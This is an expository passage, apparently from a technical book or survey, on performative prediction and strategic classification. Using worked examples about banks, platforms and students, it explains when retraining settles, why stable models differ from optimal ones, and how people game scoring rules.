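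The assumption that a given model always produces the same data fails when the population has memory. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a music service whose listeners have been shaped by every playlist it has recommended. In 2022, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj modeled each round's population as a blend of the previous population and the one the new model would produce by itself. They proved that retraining converges under a suitable sensitivity condition. If the blend is half and half, the coin still reaches 0.25, but each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 80.

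### Strong feedback

Hardt studies populations that respond too strongly for the original theorem. He assumes that part of each outcome, the stable signal, does not depend on the model. For a video platform predicting how long visitors will watch, the signal might be a video's quality. The average watch time is s + bf, where s is the signal, f is the prediction, and b is the strength of the feedback from displaying promising videos prominently. Each round of ordinary retraining replaces f with s + bf, so the predictions generally diverge if b is above 1.

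Hardt's remedy is regularization, which here adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. The update becomes (s + bf)/(1 + δ). If b is positive, retraining converges to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever δ exceeds b − 1.

This makes retraining settle but doesn't make the predictions accurate. If b is 2 and δ is 3, the platform ends up predicting s/2 while visitors watch for 2s, four times as long. The videos are still ranked correctly, which may be all the platform needs. But if promotion helps some videos more than others, the ranking can be wrong too. A video with s = 1 and b = 2 gets a prediction of 0.5, while a better one with s = 1.2 and b = 0 gets 0.3.

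A bank might prefer to find a stable model by a cleverer method than retraining. Perdomo and colleagues showed that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the parameters have a limited range and the loss is convex with a bounded slope. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one becomes PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. That is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even with a quadratic loss and a population that responds linearly. They also warn that a penalty large enough to bring εβ/γ below 1 may remove the stable models worth finding.

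### Settling on a mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo need no limit on how people respond, because they change what has to settle. Their result concerns online algorithms, which update a model after each new record. The regret of such an algorithm is the total loss of the models it used, minus the total loss of the single model that, in hindsight, does best on the same records. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. Gradient descent has sublinear regret when losses are convex and have bounded slopes.

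Suppose a bank runs any deterministic algorithm with sublinear regret on a bounded loss, keeps all T models, and picks one at random, with equal chances, for each new applicant. Farina and Perdomo proved that, in expectation, no single model would beat this mixture by more than Regret(T)/T on the data the mixture produces. The mixture is therefore approximately stable, and the approximation improves as T grows. The result does not guarantee that any single model, including the latest, is stable.

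The proof is short because regret guarantees already hold against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so they also cover a population that reacts to the model. The algorithm receives only one record from each population, but the resulting errors are zero on average.

In the alternating example, suppose the forecaster retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. The forecasts are then 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed forecast would have done much better over the whole record. Yet despite this stability, each forecast is badly wrong, because the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2 and 1 whenever it is slightly lower. A forecaster who grouped the outcomes by the model in use when they occurred would want to change every model.

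For populations with memory, Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result about the sequence of models already used. No fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that the sequence produced. This result applies in hindsight and doesn't cover what would happen if the bank used those models again.

Collecting enough models can also take a long time. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might gather hundreds of thousands of records a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their faster algorithm needs roughly d·log(1/a) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. For 20 parameters and an error of 0.01, this is about 90, ignoring constants and smaller factors. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the bank can also average the parameters of the resulting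 models into a single stable model.

The algorithm requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which no mixture comes close to being stable. For each mixture the bank could use, there is a single model whose loss would be at least 1/4 lower on the data that mixture produces. The guarantee therefore does not extend to neural networks in general.

### What a bank can check

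The bank chooses its loss function, so it can calculate γ and β from the formula and the range of its data. It can also raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters. The penalty may be necessary because the usual choices, squared loss and logarithmic loss, are not strongly convex on every record without it.

Sensitivity is much harder to check because it depends on how borrowers respond to the model. The condition covers every pair of possible models, but the bank will deploy only a few. Comparing two deployments can give a lower bound on ε, but it can't show that ε is small for every pair. Even the lower bound would be unreliable if a recession changed the borrowers between deployments.

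Farina and Perdomo argue that the condition is false in many real applications, because people often act on thresholds. A school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a student's prospects jump at the cutoff. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for a large and varied student body, because a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff and so changes the population little. The jump is a serious problem if many students have almost the same score, or if one decision affects everybody.

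If the response is linear and nothing else is changing, three successive models are enough to measure the feedback. Hardt's method divides the second change in the model by the first. The coin's first three models are 0, 0.2 and 0.24, so the feedback is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. The forecaster can then calculate the stable value, 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, without retraining again. If the environment drifts between rounds, the calculation can give the wrong answer.

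Stability is easier to check than the conditions that guarantee it. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the bank only has to fit a new model to the data produced by its current one and see whether the two models match. With a finite sample they will rarely match exactly, so in practice the bank has to check whether the new model fits noticeably better.

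## Theory: a stable model need not be a good one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so a bank that has one sees no reason to change it. But the bank cannot tell from its records how well a different model would do, because that model would produce different records. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the available models, and a stable model often does not.

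Take the coin again, with μ and ε both 0.2. When X is +1, the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ and the actual chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Under squared loss, the performative risk is the squared error of the forecast plus the uncertainty of the toss:

PR(θ) = (0.8θ − 0.2)² + (0.7 + 0.2θ)(0.3 − 0.2θ) = 0.6θ² − 0.4θ + 0.25.

This is lowest at θ = 1/3. (Tosses where X is −1 are a mirror image and give the same answer.)

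| | Stable model, θ = 0.25 | Optimal model, θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of heads | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual frequency of heads | 75% | 76.7% |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Uncertainty of the toss | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecast is nearly seven points too high, but it makes heads more common and so makes the toss easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues found that a single forecaster has the same incentive to exaggerate. If a higher forecast made heads less common instead, with ε at −0.2, the optimal model would understate the chance of heads, forecasting 64.3 per cent when the actual frequency was 67.1.

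### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two terms. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a model that might replace it, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The learning term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), measures how well the new model fits the population as it is. The steering term, in square brackets, is the change in loss from moving the population.

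Suppose the forecaster replaces the coin's stable model with the optimal one. On the existing tosses, the new model's loss is 0.1944, worse than the old model's 0.1875. Deploying the new model changes the coin, which lowers the model's loss to 0.1833. A forecaster who compared the two models on existing data would therefore reject the better one, and retraining makes the same comparison. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, liken a stable model to someone who hears their own opinions repeated and takes this as confirmation.

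A model can give the correct probability for everyone and still leave outcomes hard to predict. Perdomo proved that a model's forecasts can match the actual chance of the outcome for every kind of person while its performative risk is as high as that of any alternative. For example, if a forecast of 50 per cent makes an event happen half the time, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Other forecasts might have made the event almost certain, but no one could learn this from the records.

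The optimal model can also be bad, because performative risk measures only predictability. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, each outcome has an average of θx, where x is a fixed positive feature, and its spread grows with its average. Every model is stable, since outcomes always follow the prediction. The optimal model has θ = 0, which makes every outcome zero and therefore perfectly predictable. If the outcomes were students' marks, the optimal model would make every student score zero.

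A school that cares about marks should therefore include them in its loss function. Perdomo notes that the same framework allows a loss of −y, which directly rewards high outcomes. The school would then be choosing a model by its effect on marks, so it would have little reason to call the output a prediction.

### How far apart the two models can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. Here ε is the sensitivity and γ is the curvature from the convergence theorem. Miller and colleagues define L as a limit on how much the loss on a record can change when the record moves by one unit.

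The proof bounds the distance d between the stable model and the optimal one. The stable model minimizes the loss on its own data, and the loss has curvature of at least γ, so on that data the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimal model's loss after deployment can't exceed the stable model's, (γ/2)d² is at most Lεd, and therefore d is at most 2Lε/γ.

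For the coin, γ is 2 and L is at most 1, so the two models are at most 0.2 apart, and the true distance is 0.083.

The bound is less useful when L is large. Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst available model. It can be illustrated with a shop that chooses an advertising level θ between 0 and 10, which costs θ²/2. The shop earns θz, where demand z is 0.75θ. Its loss is its costs minus its earnings.

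At θ = 10, demand is 7.5 and the shop makes a profit of 25. Judging by its records, the shop seems to be overspending, because cutting θ to 7.5 would raise the profit to 28.1 if demand stayed at 7.5. But demand falls with advertising, so the profit drops to 14.1. The shop keeps retraining and cutting, and ends up with no advertising, no demand and no profit. This is the only stable point. The convergence theorem's conditions all hold, since εβ/γ is 0.75. The bound on the distance is 15, which is uninformative because the whole range is 10.

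The same thing happens in this family of examples whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. So retraining can converge to a bad model even when the model's influence on the population is weak enough to guarantee convergence.

### Finding the optimal model

The shop could have found the best advertising level by experimenting. This is harder for a model with many parameters, because performative risk may have several low points even when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Miller and colleagues proved that performative risk is also convex, and so has no misleading low points, if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the population satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. This condition applies when someone deploys a model whose parameters are a weighted average of two other models' parameters. It requires that any fixed model's loss on the resulting data is no higher than the same weighted average of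 its losses on the two original models' data.

The coin satisfies this condition. Its performative risk is (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ + 1/4, which is convex until ε reaches 1/2, the threshold in the theorem. For some populations, performative risk stays convex under much stronger influence. In a toy election where a forecast margin shifts the actual margin in proportion to the model's parameters, performative risk under squared loss is convex however large the shift.

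Even with a convex risk, the bank cannot calculate which parameter changes would lower the risk, because it doesn't know how borrowers would respond. It could deploy slightly altered models and compare their losses, but with d parameters it would need roughly d²/Δ² records to get within Δ of the lowest risk. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for populations that shift in proportion to the parameters. The bank deploys randomly chosen models and estimates the shift by ordinary regression, then searches for the best model on simulated data. This takes roughly d/Δ records if the data and the model have a similar number of dimensions.

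In tests on a simulated credit market, the two-stage method needed a few thousand records, while the trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million. When influence was weak, both were clearly more accurate than algorithms that look for a stable model. The comparison favors the two-stage method, though, because the simulated borrowers change their features in just the way it assumes. A real bank would also have to base loans on randomly chosen models.

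Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more cautious approach by Jagadeesan and colleagues, which can rule out models without deploying them. After deploying one model, the bank can calculate any other model's loss on the resulting data. The other model's performative risk can be lower than this loss by at most Lε times the distance between the two models. In the coin example, θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25 on the stable model's data and is 0.25 away from the stable model, so its performative risk is at least 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. This is worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so the forecaster can discard θ = 0 without deploying it. For θ = 1/3, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.178, which is below 0.1875, so that model is worth testing. The method needs a reliable upper limit on ε, which is what a bank is least able to check.

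Proving that a model is optimal is hard for the same reason. A bank can use the data it has to test whether its model is stable, but whether the model is optimal depends on what would happen under every model the bank has not used.

### Performative power

How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure of a firm's power over its users. Let z(u) be the current data of person u, such as the minutes they spend on one kind of video, and let z_f(u) be what their data would be if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

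P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over people of E dist(z(u), z_f(u)),

where dist is a chosen measure of distance and E averages over chance. If the most disruptive change a platform could make to its recommendations would alter viewing by 12 minutes a day on average, its performative power over viewing is 12 minutes.

An investigator can apply the definition without knowing the platform's objective or deciding which market it operates in, often the hardest question in a competition case. The investigator can also get a lower bound by measuring the effect of a single change, such as swapping the top two search results, as a later experiment did. Adding up such effects across users assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another does. That assumption seems safer for advertisements than for videos that people share.

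Hardt and colleagues proved that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum. A firm with no power therefore gains nothing from steering, just as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. The bound can be very loose. If the coin's forecaster can choose any θ from 0 to 1/2, it can change at most one toss in twenty, so P is 0.05 and the bound is 0.2, but moving from the stable model to the optimal one gains only 0.004.

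Competition makes firms behave more like retrainers. Hardt and colleagues consider several firms that have equal influence over the same population and that each account for their own effect on the data. As the number of firms grows, their models approach the stable model. If they collude, they choose the optimal model, as a monopolist would. In the coin example, the equilibrium with n forecasters is θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/n).

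| Number of forecasters | Forecast chance of heads | Actual frequency of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Very many | 75% | 75% |

Competition improves the forecasts here by removing the reward for exaggeration, although every firm's loss is higher than the monopolist's. In a separate model, people change their features to be accepted by a firm, and two firms with interchangeable services are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. That result depends on customers always choosing the better offer and being able to switch freely. Many users of large platforms probably can't leave so easily.

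### What survives strong influence

Hardt showed that retraining with a penalty can settle even when a model's influence is too strong for the convergence theorem. To see what it learns, write the average outcome for each item, such as a video, as

a·f* + b·f,

where a is the (positive) strength of the stable signal f*, and b is the strength of the feedback from the prediction f.

Retraining with a penalty δ sets each item's prediction v to the value that minimizes the average of (Y − v)² + δv², where Y is the outcome. If m is the average outcome, that average equals (v − m)² + δv² plus a constant. Setting the slope, 2(v − m) + 2δv, to zero gives v = m/(1 + δ), so each round replaces f with (a·f* + b·f)/(1 + δ).

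The fixed point is a·f*/(1 + δ − b), and each round therefore multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining converges from every starting point if |b| is less than 1 + δ, and otherwise it generally doesn't. The same condition applies to negative feedback. If drivers respond to a traffic forecast with b = −2, for example, the penalty δ has to exceed 1 to guarantee convergence.

The fixed point is the stable signal multiplied by a positive constant, so it ranks the items in the same order. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform are 90 per cent the result of display ranking and 10 per cent the result of quality. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the fixed point is 0.1f*/(1 − 0.9), which is f* itself. The effect of the initial ranking eventually disappears, though it takes 22 rounds to shrink by nine tenths.

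When b is above 1, the penalty affects the ranking of items as well as convergence. Without it, the stable model is a·f*/(1 − b), a negative multiple of the signal. Suppose outcomes are measured relative to the average item and b is 2. The stable model then predicts −a·f*, which ranks the best item last, and the outcomes match the predictions, since a·f* + 2(−a·f*) = −a·f*. Ordinary retraining moves away from this model. But a platform that used Hardt's shortcut, which calculates the unpenalized stable model from three successive models, would rank its items in reverse order. Such a platform should rank by the penalized model instead.

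Uneven feedback can upset the ranking here too, as it did in the earlier watch-time example. Suppose video A has a signal of 0.10 and feedback of 0.5, while video B has a slightly weaker signal of 0.09 and feedback of 0.8, perhaps because people rarely find it unless the platform promotes it. With no penalty, retraining from zero gives these predictions:

| Round | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
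| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.220 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The order reverses in the second round and stays reversed. Neither video's feedback is strong enough to prevent convergence, and the final predictions are accurate, because B does get more than twice as many clicks. This may satisfy a platform that wants clicks, but a platform that uses clicks as a proxy for quality has a stable, accurate model that ranks the worse video first. Hardt's analysis of varying feedback allows for this outcome, so his conclusion about rankings should be read as a result about uniform feedback.

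A large enough penalty restores the order. With δ = 3, the predictions settle at 0.0286 for A and 0.0281 for B. The penalty shrinks the predictions so much that the feedback, which is proportional to them, almost disappears. But the penalty would not help a platform that shows the video with the highest prediction first, because shrinking every prediction leaves the display unchanged.

For rankings, Hardt proposes rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. He proves that when positive feedback is uniform, this recovers the order of the signal however strong the feedback is. The method fails for the two videos, though. If the platform rescales their predictions so that the squares sum to 1, B ends up with almost four times A's score.

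Hardt's result allows the model to change how often each kind of item appears, provided none disappears. A platform that stops showing videos with low predictions breaks this condition, and it will never learn that it was wrong about them. Lee and Zrnic show that when part of the shift comes from outside causes, retraining works even when the population responds more strongly to the model. If outside causes always account for at least a share α of the shift, the limit on ε rises from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). The stable model then keeps changing, however, and large outside shifts can leave the bank well behind it.

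### When a trial misleads

So far, the forecaster has seen the whole population. A company usually tries a model on some of its users first, and those users may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a new model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the trial drivers make the predictions come true and the other drivers do the opposite. The model then looks accurate during the trial, and each round of retraining on the trial data fits it more closely to drivers who behave as it predicts.

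Rodemann and colleagues proved an upper bound on a retrained model's excess loss in an unchanged population. Suppose a company retrains the model T times on n people, at most m of whom change their data in response in any round. The bound has two ordinary terms, which shrink as n grows, and a third that comes from people's reactions. The third term grows with m/n, so collecting more data does not remove it unless the share of people who react also falls towards zero. If the response is strong enough, this term grows exponentially with T.

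This creates a trade-off between changing people and learning about them. An employment office that uses its predictions to send more jobseekers to training may help more of them, but it then has weaker grounds for applying the model to anyone else.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. With 95 per cent probability, a refitted model's loss in the original population would exceed its loss on the changed sample by at most about 0.3. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this bound, and the reactions of 3 per cent of the sample account for the other 0.29. For comparison, predicting a 50 per cent chance for everybody gives a loss of 0.69.

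The 0.3 figure is a worst-case limit, so the actual gap may have been far smaller. The records included no historical predictions, and some of the 1,816 people's data would presumably have changed even without a prediction. The calculation is best read as showing how quickly the guarantee weakens.

Their practical advice is to release the model fitted before anyone reacted, instead of retraining it as usual, and to use the later rounds only to estimate how many people will react. This gives the company the strongest guarantee for the wider population, though the model may not have the lowest loss. The estimate also assumes that the trial users are a random sample of the population, so a trial on drivers from a single city would not meet that assumption.

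## Theory: people who respond to a score on purpose

The distribution map describes how a population responds to a model, whatever the reason. If people respond because they want a better decision, a theorist can derive the map from what they would gain and how difficult or expensive each change would be.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents find out, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number of books becomes a poor predictor of a child's success.

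### The game

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had already studied spam in a similar way. An email provider chooses a filter, and spammers then rewrite their messages with that filter in mind. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts. Many earlier models assumed that the spammer wants to harm the provider as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer thought this too pessimistic, because a spammer wants to make money, and that goal is not exactly the opposite of the provider's.

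In Hardt and colleagues' model, an institution publishes a rule f that gives each set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change their features only if they can get accepted at a cost below 2. The institution wants to accept the people who were qualified before any changes. Every change therefore counts as gaming in this model, which leaves out applicants who become better qualified.

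The performatively optimal rule is the one that works best for the institution after people have responded to it. An institution that retrains is looking for a stable rule instead, as in the general theory.

### How far people move

Suppose that the institution gives each person a score w·x, which is the sum of their features multiplied by the weights w. Each extra point is worth one unit to the person, and changing x to x′ costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so a change twice as large costs four times as much. The person maximizes

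w·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The slope of this expression is w − (x′ − x)/ε. Setting it to zero gives the best response:

x′ = x + εw.

People change each feature in proportion to its weight. A larger ε means features are easier to change, so people change them all more. This ε is also the sensitivity in the convergence theorem, because rules with weights w and v produce populations that are ε‖w − v‖ apart.

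Everyone's score rises by the same amount, w·(εw) = ε‖w‖², wherever they started. If the weights are 2 and 1 and ε is 0.4, people raise the first feature by 0.8 and the second by 0.4, which adds 2 points to their score. Brückner and Scheffer found the same uniform shift for spammers whose losses are proportional to a message's spam score. The provider's best reply was to demand a wider safety margin for spam than for ordinary mail.

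With a cutoff, only some people respond. Applicants already above it have nothing to gain, and those far below it would have to change too much for it to be worthwhile. The rest do just enough to reach it.

### Two applicants and a cutoff

A bank lends to anyone who scores at least 9. An applicant who would repay scores 10, and one who would default scores 8. The cutoff separates the two correctly until they learn about it.

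| Who can respond | Repayer's highest possible score | Defaulter's highest possible score | A cutoff that accepts only the repayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Both can add 2 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Both can add 4 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Only the defaulter can add 4 | 10 | 12 | None |

If both applicants can add 2 points, the defaulter reaches 9 and gets a loan. The bank can prevent this by raising the cutoff to 11, which only the repayer can reach. If both can add 4, a cutoff of 13 also accepts only the repayer. But if only the defaulter can add 4, the defaulter outscores the repayer, and a cutoff of 11 accepts only the defaulter. A defaulter with this advantage resembles the exploiter in adversarial Goodhart.

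The repayer's original score is 2 points higher than the defaulter's, so the bank can tell them apart as long as the defaulter can add less than 2 points more than the repayer. In this example, how much people raise their scores doesn't matter if they all raise them equally. The score loses information when some people can raise it more than others. That difference can also make the score more informative if it favors people who repay. If only the repayer could add 4 points, the two applicants would be easier to tell apart than before.

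A higher cutoff also makes things harder for good applicants. The repayer was acceptable with a score of 10 but now needs another point. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes this point about fully qualified people whom the institution could have identified as qualified, but who must make an extra effort because others might game the rule.

In a 2023 paper, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart consider a statistician who has clean past data but knows that people will manipulate their features later, at a known cost. Their solution is to work out how people would have altered the past data in response to each possible set of weights, and to judge the weights on that altered data. If the cost depends on the absolute size of a change, the statistician only has to lower the formula's constant term, which is much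 like raising the cutoff from 9 to 11. If it depends on the percentage change, people with larger values alter them by more, and the statistician has to reduce the weights.

### Muddled information

Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study unequal responses in a model they had introduced a year earlier in *Muddled Information*. Each person has a natural action η (eta), which is what they would do if nobody were scoring them, and a gaming ability g. The bank wants to know η but sees only

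x = η + m·w·g,

where w is the weight the bank puts on x, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate or how much is at stake. If everyone had the same g, gaming would add a constant, which the bank could subtract. When g varies, a high x may come from a high η or from skill at gaming, and the bank cannot tell which.

Suppose η and g are unrelated, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and m is 1. The bank estimates η as wx. Its error is (w − 1)η + w²g, so its average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

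| Weight on the record | How the bank might arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignoring the record | 1 |
| 1 | Fitting to data from before anyone gamed | 1 |
| 0.68 | Retraining until the weight stops changing | 0.318 |
| 0.59 | Choosing the weight with the lowest error after people respond | 0.289 |

Once people respond to the weight that was perfect for honest data, using it is no better than ignoring the record. Each retraining replaces the weight w with 1/(1 + w²), so it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and so on, approaching a stable value of 0.68, which is still too high.

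Frankel and Kartik proved that the optimal weight is lower than any positive stable weight. At the stable weight, the bank is making the best use of the data it has, so a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit. But a lower weight also gives people less reason to game the score, which makes the data more informative. When η and g are unrelated, the optimal weight is at least about 79 per cent of the stable one. In some cases where they are related, the stable rule is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the optimal rule is almost perfect.

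As with the coin, retraining would move the bank away from the optimal weight. If the bank used a weight of 0.59, retraining on the resulting records would give 0.74. Frankel and Kartik argue that competing lenders would end up at the stable weight, and that government policy or collusion might make their decisions more accurate.

The main result of *Muddled Information* is that the record becomes less informative as the stakes rise. At the stable weight, the record accounts for 68 per cent of the variation in η when m is 1, but only 34 per cent when m is 4. So a credit score might predict repayment less well if landlords and employers began using it too, because people would have more reason to manipulate it.

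Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defense, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works. Most of the theory assumes that everyone knows the rule exactly, but in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) people estimate it from examples. If only some people find out the rule, people's responses become more unequal, so partial secrecy could do more damage than publishing the rule.

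### Choosing a rule that is hard to game

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a rule when each set of features can be assigned an effort level. Moving to a set with a higher level takes effort equal to the difference, and moving to a lower one takes none. Anyone who can reach the lowest level the rule accepts will get in, so the rule's other details make no difference. The institution can therefore rank people by the effort level of their features and choose a cutoff. The algorithm tries different cutoffs on past data and picks the one that makes the fewest errors, allowing for how far people could move. Features that are easy to fake, such as the number of books, add little to the effort level and so count for little.

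For more general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The model also assumes that everyone has the same cost function, so it leaves out the kind of inequality that defeated the bank in the two-applicant example.

They tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used their judgment to set how difficult each change would be for a spammer. Removing a web link was hard because spammers need it, while changing the number of words was easy. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed difficulties were somewhat wrong. But they calculated the spammers' changes from a formula based on these difficulties, so the test shows only that the method tolerates some error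 in its assumptions.

Brückner and Scheffer's test is stronger because it used real emails that arrived after the training data. They trained several filters on samples of 400 old emails from each of four collections, then tested them on 80 batches of later mail. Their best filter did significantly better than a standard one on 69 batches and worse on 6. However, the spammers who wrote the later emails were presumably trying to beat the filters of their own day, not the ones in the experiment. The advantage also shrank as the training data grew on the one collection where Brückner and Scheffer varied the amount. Some of it may therefore have come from greater caution with small samples rather than from anticipating what spammers would do.

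### Studying or cheating

Treating every response as gaming can lead an institution to discourage behavior it wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a student with a limited amount of effort and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores.

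If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating raises it more than an hour of studying. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. If every hour adds points at these same rates, studying is the best choice for any test weight between one third and two thirds.

No grading scheme works if cheating is easy enough. To match an hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour instead, 24 minutes of each would be enough, and the student could use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the scores further. Every scheme that rewards higher scores would then reward cheating and copying over studying.

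Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some grading scheme will produce the desired effort unless students can replace it with less effort of other kinds. A weighted sum of the scores is always enough, provided the teacher's scheme never penalizes a higher score. They assume the teacher knows how each kind of effort affects each score, and that students respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to accept-or-reject decisions and to people who may not fully understand the rule or the effects of their effort.

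Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare system that predicted risk partly from a family's use of public services. Eubanks argued that such a tool could lead families to avoid food stamps or public housing they needed, for fear of a high score.

### Why improvement requires causal knowledge

A teacher knows that studying causes learning, but an institution often knows only that a behavior is correlated with the quality it wants. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more, which raises their skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute. The company's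 records may fit both explanations equally well.

Miller and colleagues define a rule's improvement as the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average outcome before. They say a rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because the definition uses averages, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most people game it.

Designing rules that lead to improvement is provably at least as hard as discovering what causes what. The proof uses two directly linked quantities, A and B, and a designer who doesn't know which causes the other. The designer must find a rule that raises the average of B when people can change only A, or report failure if there is none. Such a rule exists if A causes B but not if B causes A, because changing A would then have no effect on B. Anyone who could always solve the design problem could therefore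 find the direction of every such link, which is often impossible from records alone. The proof assumes that some change in a cause will raise the average of its effect.

Good rules are still possible, because an institution can run an experiment to find out what causes what. Miller and colleagues conclude only that an institution is unlikely to succeed without some form of causal reasoning. Intuition can be a poor substitute. For example, they point out that rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like a way to raise productivity, but the evidence suggests otherwise.

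Using only features that cause the outcome is also not enough. A test score does not cause knowledge, but a rule based on test scores can still increase knowledge if studying is the easiest way to raise them. The institution needs to know what each action causes and how much effort it takes.

### The simulated credit market

How a bank's borrowers respond to a score and what happens when the bank retrains its model on their responses are separate questions. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues assumed an answer to the first so that they could study the second. They used 18,357 borrower records from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, chosen so that about 45 per cent had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated borrowers could change three of them: the share of available credit they were using, their number of open credit lines, and their number of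 real-estate loans. The other features, such as age, stayed fixed.

The bank predicted default with logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, with a penalty on large weights. Borrowers had linear benefits and quadratic costs, as in the derivation above. To lower their predicted risk, they changed their features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the model's weights on the three changeable features. These changes did not affect whether they defaulted.

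Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, both of which borrowers could change, a large ε made the model oscillate. Of the values tested in the main simulation, only 0.01 met the conditions of the convergence theorem. At that value, borrowers barely respond. If the model gives a feature a weight of 0.1, they change that feature by a thousandth of a standard deviation.

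Retraining can settle under far stronger responses. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) reran the simulation with three equal groups. One group responded to the current model, one to the previous model, and one to the model before that. Retraining still settled when ε was 25, meaning borrowers change the same feature by two and a half standard deviations. During the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2.4 per cent more favorable predictions than the slowest, but the difference later disappeared.

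In both studies, the researchers assumed how borrowers would respond instead of observing it. The starting records were real, but a formula produced every later change, and nobody had measured how burdensome it would be for a real borrower to close a credit line. The results show how retraining behaves if borrowers respond this way, but they are not evidence that borrowers do.

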